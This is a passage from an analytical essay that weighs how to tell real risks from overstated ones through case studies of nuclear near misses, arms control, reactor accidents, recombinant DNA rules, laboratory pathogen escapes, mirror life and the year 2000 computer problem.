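Whether Petrov's decision was lucky depends on what "luck" means. Pelopidas could count it as luck because Petrov departed from protocol. If luck means that the risk actually run was high, we also need to know what other officers would have done. If 99 out of 100 would have reacted as Petrov did, the world was relying on a dependable human reaction that was not in the rules. The chance of disaster was close to even if only half would have done so.

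Kalanyos (2025), in *What Luck Has to Do With It*, objects to putting probabilities on luck because luck lies outside what risk management covers. He is right that nobody can calculate the odds in Petrov's case with any confidence. But if we refuse even a rough estimate, we can't tell a system that was nearly certain to fail from one that somebody's common sense would nearly always have saved.

### Why near misses support opposite conclusions

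People disagree about whether near misses show that the system is robust, because some barrier stopped every accident, or fragile, because of how many barriers failed first. Experts also disagree about which events were close calls, as Unal (2022) notes in a later Chatham House paper.

Lewis and colleagues list thirteen cases between 1962 and 2002 in which they think somebody nearly used nuclear weapons. Bennett finds twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons, seriously considered it or might have considered it, and another thirteen close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonation.

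If each of the thirteen cases had a 20% chance of ending in nuclear use, the world would have escaped all of them only about 5% of the time, so an average risk that high is unlikely. With a 5% chance in each case, it would have escaped them all about half the time, and with a 0.1% chance, nearly always. The record fits both of these lower figures, although the chance of at least one nuclear attack is about 50% with the first and about 1% with the second. The cases also differed greatly in kind, and most possible attacks would not have led to human extinction.

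The details of each case can narrow this range by showing whether a planned check prevented disaster, as in 1979 and 1980, or something unplanned did, such as the damaged switch at Goldsboro or Petrov's departure from the rules.

Sagan used these details to compare two theories of how organisations handle dangerous technology. On one theory, careful training and many backups can make even a complicated system very safe. On the other, some accidents are bound to happen because the parts of a complicated system affect one another in ways that nobody foresees. Sagan found more support for the second theory in the American nuclear record than he had expected.

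The bomber that crashed in Greenland in 1968 is one of his best examples. It was there partly as a backup for the American early-warning radar at Thule. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviets had destroyed it. The bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If one of its bombs had exploded and destroyed the radar, commanders in the United States could have mistaken the accident for the start of a Soviet attack, so the backup had added a new way for a false alarm to happen.

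According to Kalanyos, Sagan mentions luck in the Cuban missile crisis but cautions against overstating its role, because many other factors shaped the outcome.

American officials have relied on the clean record as evidence of safety. In the mid-1970s a review found that nobody could predict how likely the country's weapons were to explode in some kinds of accident. The National Security Archive reports that senior officials thought it acceptable to do more studies and improve the stockpile gradually, because no accidental detonation had yet occurred. But the official target was a risk of no more than one in a million per year for the whole arsenal. Even if the annual risk had been 5%, there would have been a 21% chance of no accidental detonation in the thirty years after 1945, so the clean record was very weak evidence that the arsenal met its target.

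Sandia's experts disagreed with this "laissez-faire" approach and listed four weapons that needed urgent attention, including the B53 bomb. In September 1980, a technician in a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a metal socket that pierced the missile's fuel tank. The missile later exploded, killing one man and throwing its warhead, a version of the B53, out of the silo. The warhead did not detonate. According to Schlosser, the accident helped Sandia's engineers argue for safer designs, although the last of the older weapons were not retired until after the Cold War.

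Experiments on near misses have found that people often take such escapes as reassurance. An essay in Armed Forces Journal illustrates the mistake with two drivers whose brakes fail because they neglected them. One stops safely, and the other kills a child who steps into the road. The first driver was just as careless as the second and would be foolish to skip the repair.

### Why so few countries have the bomb

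The spread of nuclear weapons provides a different kind of test, because some countries joined the treaty against it and others did not. In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Nine countries have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

Kennedy's forecast, like the first ozone forecast, described what might happen without successful prevention, so the fact that it didn't come true does not show that he exaggerated. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty can explain only part of the difference between his forecast and the outcome in 1975. The treaty had been in force for only five years, and two of the countries most able to build a bomb, West Germany and Japan, did not ratify it until 1975 and 1976.

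A sceptic can also say that most of the treaty's members did not want nuclear weapons anyway. Suppose 110 countries are deciding whether to join, and ten of them want the bomb. The other 100 all join, along with two of the ten. Even if the treaty has no effect, only 2% of members will try to build a bomb, compared with every non-member, so the treaty will look extremely effective.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated each country's willingness to accept such limits from its record of joining other nuclear agreements, and adjusted for this when comparing members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a simple count, but it depends on how well a country's other agreements reflect what its government wants. Few countries have tried to build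 a bomb, so a handful of cases can also affect the result.

The histories of individual countries suggest that both explanations are partly right. Sweden worked on a bomb in the 1950s and had largely given up the idea by the time it signed the treaty in 1968. South Korea had a secret programme in the 1970s and stopped it under heavy American pressure. Many of America's allies could do without a bomb because the United States had promised to defend them. Mueller would say that most governments saw little use for nuclear weapons, which seems right for most countries but doesn't explain South Korea, or Iraq and Libya, which sought the bomb as members of the treaty and did not get it.

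### What the end of New START changes

New START was the last treaty limiting the American and Russian strategic arsenals, the long-range weapons that each country aims at the other. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections and regular data exchanges. It expired in February 2026. The American government has not engaged constructively with Russia or China on nuclear arms since, according to *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026).

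The inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The legal limit and the prospect of resuming the checks ended in 2026. Both countries can now move stored warheads onto their missiles, and each has less reliable information about what the other is doing. A larger deployed arsenal would make a war more destructive and create more opportunities for accidents. The switches and locks inside the bombs, the hotline and the Non-Proliferation Treaty remain. But many countries joined that treaty partly because the nuclear states promised to work towards disarmament, and they may now doubt that promise.

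The lapse removed a precaution, but it won't provide a clear test for a long time. If it raised the annual risk of nuclear war from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of ten more years without one would fall only from 99% to 90%. Changes in the size of the arsenals and the number of close calls should show up sooner. Mueller would expect larger arsenals to make little difference, since leaders would still have no good reason to fight.

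Kimball's larger concern is that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are adding AI to their nuclear command systems with no new limits in place. He warns that this could leave commanders less time for judgement and encourage them to trust a machine over their own doubts. In 1983, Petrov had doubts and a few minutes to consider them.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Reactors allow a more direct comparison, because two accidents damaged the core of a power reactor and had very different results.

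In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The thick steel and reinforced concrete building around the reactor kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. People living nearby received, on average, a smaller radiation dose than they would from a chest X-ray.

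In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. The reactor had no containment building, and its core burned and released radioactive material for about ten days. About thirty workers and firefighters died within months, and thousands of people who were children at the time later developed thyroid cancer. The accident released more than a million times as much radioactive iodine as the one at Three Mile Island.

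The containment building at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, was designed for an accident like the one that happened there, and it worked. But the reactor also differed from the one at Chernobyl. The water that cooled its core also sustained the nuclear reaction, so losing water weakened the reaction. The reactor had shut down automatically within seconds of the first fault, and the core melted from the heat that its radioactive material continued to give off. At Chernobyl, graphite blocks sustained the reaction, which could speed up as the cooling water turned to steam. The control rods also had graphite tips, so inserting them to stop the reactor briefly increased its power. The operators had also switched off several safety systems for a test. Power surged far beyond the reactor's limit, and the resulting explosion threw off a lid weighing about 1,000 tonnes and might have breached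 even a containment building like the one at Three Mile Island.

The comparison is therefore good evidence that careful design as a whole greatly reduces the harm from a damaged core, but it can't be used to measure how much the containment building contributed. It also only partly supports the ordinary-engineering version. American engineers began enclosing reactors in the 1950s, before any commercial reactor had a serious accident, because government advisers worried about putting reactors near cities.

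Ordinary engineering also failed despite a clear warning. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the operators closed off the leak after about twenty minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer warned that operators at full power might not be so fortunate, and urged his company to send plants new instructions. The instructions had not reached Three Mile Island when the accident happened there eighteen months later.

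## Laboratory biology: rules that proved stricter than needed and rules that failed

No government has removed the switches and locks from its nuclear weapons to find out how much they matter, but biologists came much closer to running that kind of test on genetic engineering. In the 1970s they adopted strict rules against a danger nobody had observed, and within about a decade they dropped most of those rules while the number of experiments kept growing. Other biologists were working all along with microbes they knew could kill, and their safety rules have failed many times.

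### A pause before any harm

*Recombinant DNA* is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His group also planned to put the combination into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at another laboratory, telephoned to object that such bacteria might carry tumour genes into people. Berg put off that part of the experiment, as Donald Fredrickson, a former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

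Other researchers soon found an enzyme that made splicing much easier. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to hold off on two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. One kind would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside cells. The signers had no evidence that either kind was dangerous, and they later called their concern a conjecture. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone still observed the pause, and describes it as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

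About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide whether to end the pause. Most were molecular biologists, and many had little training in infectious disease. When one panel proposed elaborate precautions, Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infections, asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience with germs that could cause an epidemic. They admitted rather sheepishly that they had too little. Fredrickson notes that the experiments people feared were also the ones that could have shown whether the fear was justified. On the last morning, the scientists agreed to resume work with safeguards, although some experiments would still have to wait. Four or five people voted against the final statement.

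In June 1976 the NIH, which funds most American research of this kind, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar agreement. The guidelines gave each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out). They also set a level of biological containment, which meant using bacteria that would do badly if they escaped. At the lowest level, researchers used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that is unlikely to settle in the human gut. At the next level they used a weakened version of K-12, of which on average only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. If a million of these escaped, there would be about a 1% chance that any survived.

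Many people thought even the NIH guidelines were too lax. On the day they were issued, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was debating a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015).

### Testing the feared experiment

Millions of people had already been exposed to the tumour virus SV40 by accident, because manufacturers grew early polio vaccine in monkey cells and some batches contained the live virus. Scientists reviewed this episode at a smaller meeting at Asilomar in 1973 and found no sign that the several million people who had received contaminated vaccine were getting more cancer, or different cancers, than anyone else. This was only partial reassurance, because cancers can take decades to appear. But nobody had taken precautions against the virus, so precautions can't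 explain why the review found no increase in cancer.

In 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether K-12 could become a bacterium that spreads disease between people. They concluded that this was not a serious hazard. A panel at Asilomar had made similar calculations two years earlier, but Fredrickson says the debate moved too fast for people to think them through.

The NIH then tested the danger directly. Mark Israel, Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues reported the results in *Science* in 1979. They spliced DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus that can cause tumours in rodents, into weakened *E. coli*. In a laboratory with the highest level of containment, they fed the living bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. They then tested the mice for antibodies, which would show that virus had come out of the bacteria and infected the mice. Ordinary polyoma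 infects mice very easily, so the test should have detected even a little virus.

The living bacteria did not infect the mice. Some preparations of the spliced DNA did cause infections when the researchers injected them without the bacteria, but far less readily than the virus itself. Critics reasonably objected that even a weak infection had occurred by a route that does not exist in nature, and that one virus in one species could not represent every possible combination. Still, the experiment had a good chance of revealing a danger, because it used a complete virus and an animal that catches it easily. The researchers had also tested the kind of experiment that the 1974 letter asked people to defer.

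### What relaxing the rules showed

The NIH first relaxed the rules substantially in December 1978, shortly before the polyoma results came out. It revised them every few months after that and loosened them rapidly in the early 1980s. Other industrial countries did much the same. Students now splice DNA in ordinary teaching laboratories, and drug companies grow engineered bacteria in huge tanks. None of the outbreaks or cancers discussed at Asilomar has occurred.

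This is much stronger evidence of low hazard than a good safety record under the original rules would have been. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that recombinant DNA is harmless or that it would cause a serious outbreak in 10% of years without the rules, and that the rules would remove 99% of that risk. After twenty years under the rules with no serious outbreak, they should still give the second view a probability of about 49.5%, because the rules would have prevented nearly all the outbreaks anyway. If there were no serious outbreak in twenty years without the rules, that probability should fall to about 11%.

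When the NIH dropped its rules on genetic engineering, nothing much happened. This is better evidence that a technology posed little danger than the history of the ozone layer or nuclear weapons provides. The nearest comparison is the illegal production of CFC-11, when some companies ignored the rules and emissions rose at once.

A defender of the containment reading can reply that the NIH never dropped all of its rules. American researchers still need special approval to give a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors rely on to treat it, or to work with genes for the most powerful toxins. Those experiments closely resemble the first kind in the 1974 letter. The clean record is weak evidence about them, because regulators lifted the rules for experiments they already had reason to think safe, and those are not a fair sample of the rest.

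The relaxation also left ordinary precautions in place. Researchers still wear gloves, disinfect benches and mostly use bacteria that survive poorly outside the lab. They no longer suck up samples by mouth through a glass tube with a cotton plug, as many did in the 1960s. In the notation for the two versions of the containment reading, the years since 1978 are evidence about h(1 − a), the hazard that remains after ordinary good practice, rather than h, the hazard without it. They show that most of the special effort was unnecessary when ordinary good practice was followed. The results might have been different if someone had spliced the same genes into a vigorous gut bacterium and handled it carelessly.

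So the alarm of 1974 was false for most of the experiments it covered, but the pause was not necessarily a mistake. Fredrickson argues that nobody should judge Asilomar by the absence of harm, or by the later benefits of recombinant DNA, because the scientists could not have known about either. He is right about the decision, but we still need to look at the absence of harm to learn how large the hazard was.

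The caution probably delayed the research by two or three years at most. Berg later thought it may have helped the technology succeed, partly by calming the public, according to the National Library of Medicine. He was less sure in March 1977, when a television interviewer asked whether he regretted speaking out. He said it had been the right thing to do "in that time and place", but that he didn't know what he would do if he had to decide again, according to Distillations.

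### When dangerous microbes escaped

Smallpox is inherently dangerous and killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill with smallpox. She died the following month. She had worked on the floor above a laboratory studying the virus. Her mother caught a mild case and survived. Health officials traced and vaccinated hundreds of people, and the disease spread no further.

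Britain already had rules meant to prevent this. In 1973 a laboratory worker in London had caught smallpox and passed it to two people visiting another patient in hospital, both of whom died. The government then set up an advisory group to oversee work on the most dangerous germs. After Parker's death, an official inquiry concluded that she had been infected with a strain from the laboratory downstairs and criticised how the staff handled the virus. Nobody has established how it reached her. Governments later agreed to keep the remaining stocks of smallpox in only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia.

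The most serious failure may be an influenza virus that appeared in China and the Soviet Union in 1977 and spread around the world. It was almost identical to viruses from about 1950. Influenza changes constantly, so a strain that had been circulating unnoticed for 27 years should have looked quite different. The most likely explanation is that somebody had kept it in a freezer.

Researchers still dispute how the 1977 virus got out. Some suspect a laboratory accident, while others think a live vaccine trial that went wrong is more likely. *Genomic population structure associated with repeated escape of Salmonella enterica ATCC14028s*, a genetic study of a different microbe, lists the virus as a laboratory escape without qualification. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) includes it among seven well-studied cases, out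 of 70 reported incidents in which a laboratory leak led to an outbreak among the public.

If either explanation is right, medical research started a worldwide epidemic. The illness was mostly mild, and it mainly affected people under about 25, because older people were immune from exposure to similar viruses in their youth. This was luck rather than the result of any safety rule, because a virus that was new to everybody could have escaped instead.

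The SARS virus escaped from laboratories several times after health authorities had stopped the 2003 epidemic, which killed nearly 800 people. In Singapore, in August 2003, a student caught SARS from a sample that was supposed to contain a different virus. In Taiwan, that December, a researcher became infected while cleaning up a spill. Laboratory biosafety levels now run from 1 to 4, much like the old P1 to P4. The Singapore infection happened at level 3 and the Taiwan infection at level 4, according to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*. In Beijing, in spring 2004, researchers caught SARS after staff took virus they wrongly believed was dead out of a level 3 laboratory and used it in an ordinary one.

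The Singapore and Taiwan infections did not spread to anyone else. The Beijing virus spread to relatives and hospital staff, and one researcher's mother died. Health officials ended the outbreak by finding and isolating the people who had been exposed, more than 700 of them in Beijing alone. The laboratory rules had failed, but this second form of mitigation worked. Isolation had a good chance of working because people with SARS are seldom infectious before they feel ill. It would have been much less likely to stop influenza, which people can pass on before they have symptoms.

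The origin of COVID-19 is unresolved. WHO's expert advisory group found that the available evidence pointed towards spillover from animals, but it could not exclude a laboratory leak without information that China had not shared (WHO, 2025).

### Counting the accidents

Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) give the fullest recent count in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*. They searched journals, accident databases and media reports, and found 309 people, eight of whom died, who had caught infections through laboratory work from a total of 51 pathogens. They also found 16 escapes, in which a pathogen got past a barrier meant to contain it. In 12 of these, the pathogen reached the outside world.

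About 69% of the infections came from mistakes in procedure, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment. Needle injuries and spills caused most of the others with a known cause. Half of the infections involved one type of salmonella, and 109 of those came from one American outbreak in teaching and hospital laboratories. The escapes include forgotten smallpox vials that NIH staff found in a cold store in 2014 while moving laboratories.

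The worst escape was at a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, in 2019. The factory used expired disinfectant, and 10,528 people caught brucellosis, a disease that causes long-lasting fever and pain but rarely kills. That was about 34 times the total of all the other laboratory infections in the review.

The eight deaths understate the harm even from the accidents on the list, because Blacksell and colleagues counted infections only among people who worked or studied in laboratories. The count excludes the researcher's mother who died in Beijing.

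A larger problem is that many accidents never reach a journal or a newspaper. The review found 238 of its 309 infections in the United States and only five in all of Africa. American laboratories are unlikely to be that much more careless, so the difference probably reflects who publishes reports. Canadian data allow a rough check. The review found three laboratory infections there in nearly 22 years. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) used the government's own incident reports and found nine in six years, about eleven times as many per year.

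The salmonella study compared the genes of salmonella from rivers, fruit, vegetables and patients with those of a strain that companies sell to laboratories. Some were so closely related to the laboratory strain that it must have escaped on several occasions, though no list of accidents had recorded these escapes. Blacksell and colleagues accept that their figures may be "the tip of the iceberg". A follow-up, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), extended the search to 2024 and found 712 infections. It also warns that most causes are unknown or under-reported.

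Despite these gaps, the record gives some evidence that safeguards matter. In 1951 a survey of about 5,000 American laboratories found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths. The numbers appear to have fallen since then, perhaps partly because of better practice. Only three of the 309 recent infections involved pathogens in the most dangerous category, while 251 involved pathogens that require moderate care. Stricter rules may explain part of this difference, but far fewer people work with the most dangerous microbes, and nobody has the figures on hours worked needed to separate the two causes.

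American laboratories also reported 639 possible releases of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven of these led to an infection, and none of the eleven people died or infected anyone else. So in most cases where one barrier failed, the next one held. But eleven infections are too few to show that onward spread is rare. Even if each had a 20% chance of spreading, there would be a 9% chance that none did.

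Laboratory accidents support the view that past dangers were contained more than recombinant DNA does. The microbes are plainly dangerous, and the rules prevent much of the harm but not all of it. Most of the accidents have been small because many of these microbes don't spread easily between people, and because health officials caught several of the other outbreaks early. Neither reason would apply to a highly contagious new virus.

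### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed building blocks. Chemists can already make some of these molecules in the opposite form. *Mirror life* would be an organism built wholly from the opposite forms, and the first would most likely be a bacterium.

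In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence shows they would be safe. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, as do the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check, so mirror bacteria might evade all of them. Boing Boing's *Here's a great new thing to worry about* (2024) quotes the article's worst case, in which the bacteria spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

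The people who gave this warning had something to lose by it, as Berg did in 1974. Several had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal of their own field and changed their minds when they worked through the risks, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They published their reasoning in a 299-page technical report. They did not object to individual mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

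Their case is still a prediction about an organism that nobody has seen. Mirror bacteria would be at a disadvantage because they could use fewer of the nutrients around them. British government advisers have noted that a reversed structure might also make it harder for the bacteria to infect ordinary cells, even as it helped them hide from the immune system. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, which reports this, says it is too strong to claim that such a bacterium would certainly destroy all life.

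As of October 2026 no complete mirror cell exists, according to Kommersant's *Опасность зеркальной жизни?* (2026), and no research group is known to be trying to make one, according to Focus.ua's *Зеркальная жизнь — очень плохая идея*. The scientists estimated in 2024 that being able to make one was at least a decade away. The UN secretary-general's scientific advisory board now gives the same estimate and wants international rules in place first, according to PSM7's *Учені створюють нову форму життя, яка може загрожувати людству*. In July 2026 the American research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone in the world from creating mirror life, and specialists discussed the problem at a conference in Singapore in September. The main proposals are to refuse funding for attempts to make a mirror organism and to screen orders for the unusual materials it would require, but most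 of the restraint so far is voluntary.

If the restraint holds, nobody will ever make a mirror bacterium. In the formula for realised risk, m is then 1 and r is zero, whatever the value of h. The record will contain no infected laboratory workers and no near misses. In fifty years a commentator could add mirror life to a list of scares that came to nothing, and the scientists who gave the warning would have no event to cite in their defence.

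No disaster would follow a ban even if the fears behind it were mistaken. If biologists had made the 1974 pause permanent, they would never have learned that most of the experiments were harmless, and people might now credit the pause with preventing an epidemic. Diabetics would also have gone without the human insulin that engineered bacteria make, which American regulators approved in 1982.

Biologists can't determine how dangerous mirror bacteria would be with an experiment like the one on polyoma. If that experiment had gone wrong, it would have released a mouse virus that was already common in nature. A similar test of mirror bacteria would require making them first, and an escape might be impossible to reverse. Researchers can safely study individual mirror molecules, which don't reproduce, and check how well immune cells recognise them. If nobody ever makes the bacteria, these results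 will be the only measurements of how dangerous they would have been.

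## The year 2000 computer problem: comparing places that prepared with places that did not

In the late 1990s, people could test a computer for the year 2000 problem, also called the millennium bug or Y2K, by setting its clock forward, whereas nobody can safely make a mirror bacterium to see what it would do. Y2K also allows a comparison between countries and companies that spent heavily on repairs and those that spent very little, since all of them faced the deadline on the same night.

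### Two missing digits

In the early decades of computing, memory was so expensive that programmers stored each year as two digits, such as 65 for 1965. Most of them expected companies to replace the programs before the century ended, but many companies didn't. A program that calculated ages by subtracting years would correctly give the age of someone born in 1965 as 34 in 1999 (99 − 65), but would give −65 in 2000 (0 − 65). Other programs would read a credit card's expiry year of 00 as 1900 and reject a valid card as expired.

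Some programs failed before 2000. *Y2K*, an online post that recommends the repair effort as a model for AI safety, summarises a talk by Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who led repair teams. Thomas says that in 1992 a 104-year-old American woman was invited to join a class for four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88".

Programmers could expand every two-digit year to four digits, or make the program treat low numbers as years after 2000. Both methods were simple in principle but tedious, because the dates were buried in millions of lines of code. People worried even more about the chips built into medical devices, factory controls and vehicles, which were hard to check and harder to reprogram. The New York Review of Books estimated that there were about 50 billion of these chips.

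Nobody knows exactly what the work cost. The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts under the United Nations, put private spending worldwide at $200 billion. The often-quoted figure of $500 billion came from a Newsweek journalist.

### Countries that barely prepared

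Many people expected Italy to suffer badly. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) reports that the country's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and that its head estimated only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. In November a British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year.

Italy, Russia and South Korea, the countries people usually name as having spent little, had no serious trouble. Neither did the many small businesses in richer countries that had done nothing. The Cooperation Center compared spending in 50 countries, adjusted for how many automated systems each had. Its index ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, with no obvious difference in results. We would expect this pattern if the hazard was low.

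John Quiggin, an Australian economist, concludes that repairs prevented some minor problems but that most of the money was wasted, including most of the A$12 billion that Australia is thought to have spent. He says most organisations should have chosen "fix on failure", which means repairing a program only after it goes wrong. Computers had always been unreliable, so people already had ways to work around them. Engineers also design critical equipment to fail safely. Railway crossing gates, for example, drop shut when the power goes off. Quiggin's argument relies partly on these existing safeguards, so he doesn't need to claim that nothing would have broken.

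Quiggin also argues that people could have known this by 1999. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would happen that year, as organisations began financial years that ran into 2000, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

The absence of critical failures in 1999 is good evidence against a large disaster in 2000. If ten critical failures had been due in 2000, we would expect about five in 1999, and the chance of seeing none would be only about 0.5%. But if two had been due, that chance would be about one in three. The early failures were mostly in programs that use future dates, such as accounting software. A machine that uses only today's date would run normally until midnight on 31 December 1999. Companies had also repaired many of their systems by 1999,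 which could explain why that year was quiet.

Quiggin thinks organisations overspent because of how they assign blame. A manager who refused to pay for repairs would get little credit for the savings and all the blame for a breakdown, perhaps in court. A manager who overspent could say afterwards that the repairs had worked. This could plausibly explain waste, but managers would have had the same incentives if the danger had been severe.

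### The case for the repairs

The US Senate's special committee on the problem concluded the opposite in its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). It judged the spending necessary because the evidence available in 1998 and early 1999 had convinced it that the threat was real and that doing too little was too dangerous. Like Fredrickson's defence of Asilomar, this is mainly a claim about what was reasonable beforehand.

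The committee also reported evidence that supports the sceptics. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2–3% of embedded chips to fail, but after more testing they lowered their estimate to 0.001%. If there were 50 billion chips, the expected number of failures fell from at least a billion to about 500,000. Even the chips that failed often just recorded the wrong date while the machine kept running.

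Both sides had earlier positions to defend, since the committee had spent nearly two years urging people to make repairs and Quiggin had published articles in 1999 predicting that little would happen.

The committee admitted that it was surprised by how well other countries had done. Defenders of the repairs give three main explanations.

**Late starters used other people's work.** In 1996 experts expected repairs to cost $1 to $2 per line of code. Automatic tools later cut this to a few cents, according to the Cooperation Center. Repairing an accounting program of 500,000 lines would have cost at least $500,000 at the early price, but $15,000 at three cents a line. Software companies also corrected products they sold worldwide, and engineers could learn from tests in other countries which machines they could ignore. Low spending therefore doesn't mean a country did little to reduce the danger.

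Quiggin replies that borrowed work can't have helped much if the danger was in vast numbers of devices that each needed checking. This is a fair objection to the alarm about embedded chips, but it doesn't apply to shared software. He also asks why Australia didn't wait and borrow others' work, as Italy did. Australia probably could have saved money that way, but somebody had to develop the tools and corrections first.

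**Another possible explanation is that some countries depended less on computers.** The committee said the United States had a quarter of the world's computers. Quiggin calls this explanation absurd for a country like Italy, where computers were everywhere, and adds that places with older machines should have suffered more. The number of computers can't explain the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria either, because the spending index already adjusts for it. Falling repair prices might explain much of that gap. Some countries may also have managed more easily without their computers. Many utilities and companies switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on duty on the night of the date change.

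**Many failures went unreported.** Thirty-two countries reported no incidents on the official international website, although news services had found many in some of them. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, said people abroad were embarrassed and kept quiet, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. The committee's list includes failed court computers in Naples and Venice, a pump failure that left 8,900 people in Russia without heating, and South Korean court summonses dated 1900. The committee could not verify every incident or confirm that the date caused each one.

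But the 32 countries included Britain, Canada and Australia, which had prepared thoroughly, so under-reporting hid failures on both sides of the comparison. Under-reporting can also hide fairly small failures only, since a government may be able to keep quiet about lost court records but not about a national blackout.

The borrowed-work explanation is the most convincing of the three. It means the comparison between countries is better evidence of how much each needed to spend than of what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything.

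### What happened when computers met the date

Tests on unrepaired systems provide more direct evidence. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its American plants to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down and let nobody in or out, and the time clocks needed to pay the workers stopped working. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear utility tried the date 1 January 2000, and the computers shut down the reactor. A reactor that switches itself off is safe, but a country that lost many of its power stations at once in midwinter would have faced a serious shortage of electricity. The British military found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired. Thomas describes all three cases in his talk.

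The Northern General Hospital in Sheffield did not protect its software for Down's syndrome screening. The program combined a blood test with the mother's age, weight and stage of pregnancy to estimate her risk. From 4 January 2000 it miscalculated mothers' ages. As a result, about 150 women, most of them over 35, were told that their risk was low when it was high. Four of them gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others had late abortions, according to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*.

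The error lasted until late May, when a routine audit uncovered it. Staff had noticed odd results but assumed they came from a different mix of women. The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error* reported that no other British hospital used the software for this purpose. Sheffield therefore could not count on another hospital to find the fault first.

This case shows that fixing on failure works only if somebody notices the failure. In 2005, Quiggin made an exception for a few critical systems that have to be available continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation. A screening program doesn't have to be, so his exception would not have covered it.

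A faulty repair caused the loss of American satellite intelligence that is often cited as another example of the bug. For about two hours on the evening of 31 December, ground stations could not process images from five reconnaissance satellites, though the satellites were unaffected. Officials traced the failure to a software patch meant to fix the year 2000 problem, according to Inside Defense (2000). Staff then processed the data by hand, and early the next day they could capture at most about 70% of the planned coverage.

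John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, explained in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000) that engineers could test the system only in segments because it was always in use. Every segment worked when tested, but the system failed when they ran together. Hamre said that the effect on military operations was insignificant and that all 2,101 of the department's repaired critical systems had otherwise worked. The incident is poor evidence of what unrepaired systems would have done, but it does show that a repair can itself cause a failure and that having the right people on duty limited the damage.

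### Real, useful and worth the money

People who argue about the year 2000 problem often conflate three claims: that the fault was real, that repairing it prevented serious harm, and that the repairs were worth all the money spent on them. The fault was certainly real, and repairs very probably prevented serious harm to particular organisations and the people who relied on them, since factories and weapons failed in the tests. But there is no comparable evidence that repairs prevented the collapse of society that some people feared. Embedded chips rarely failed, and unprepared places had only mild problems, both of which suggest a much smaller danger.

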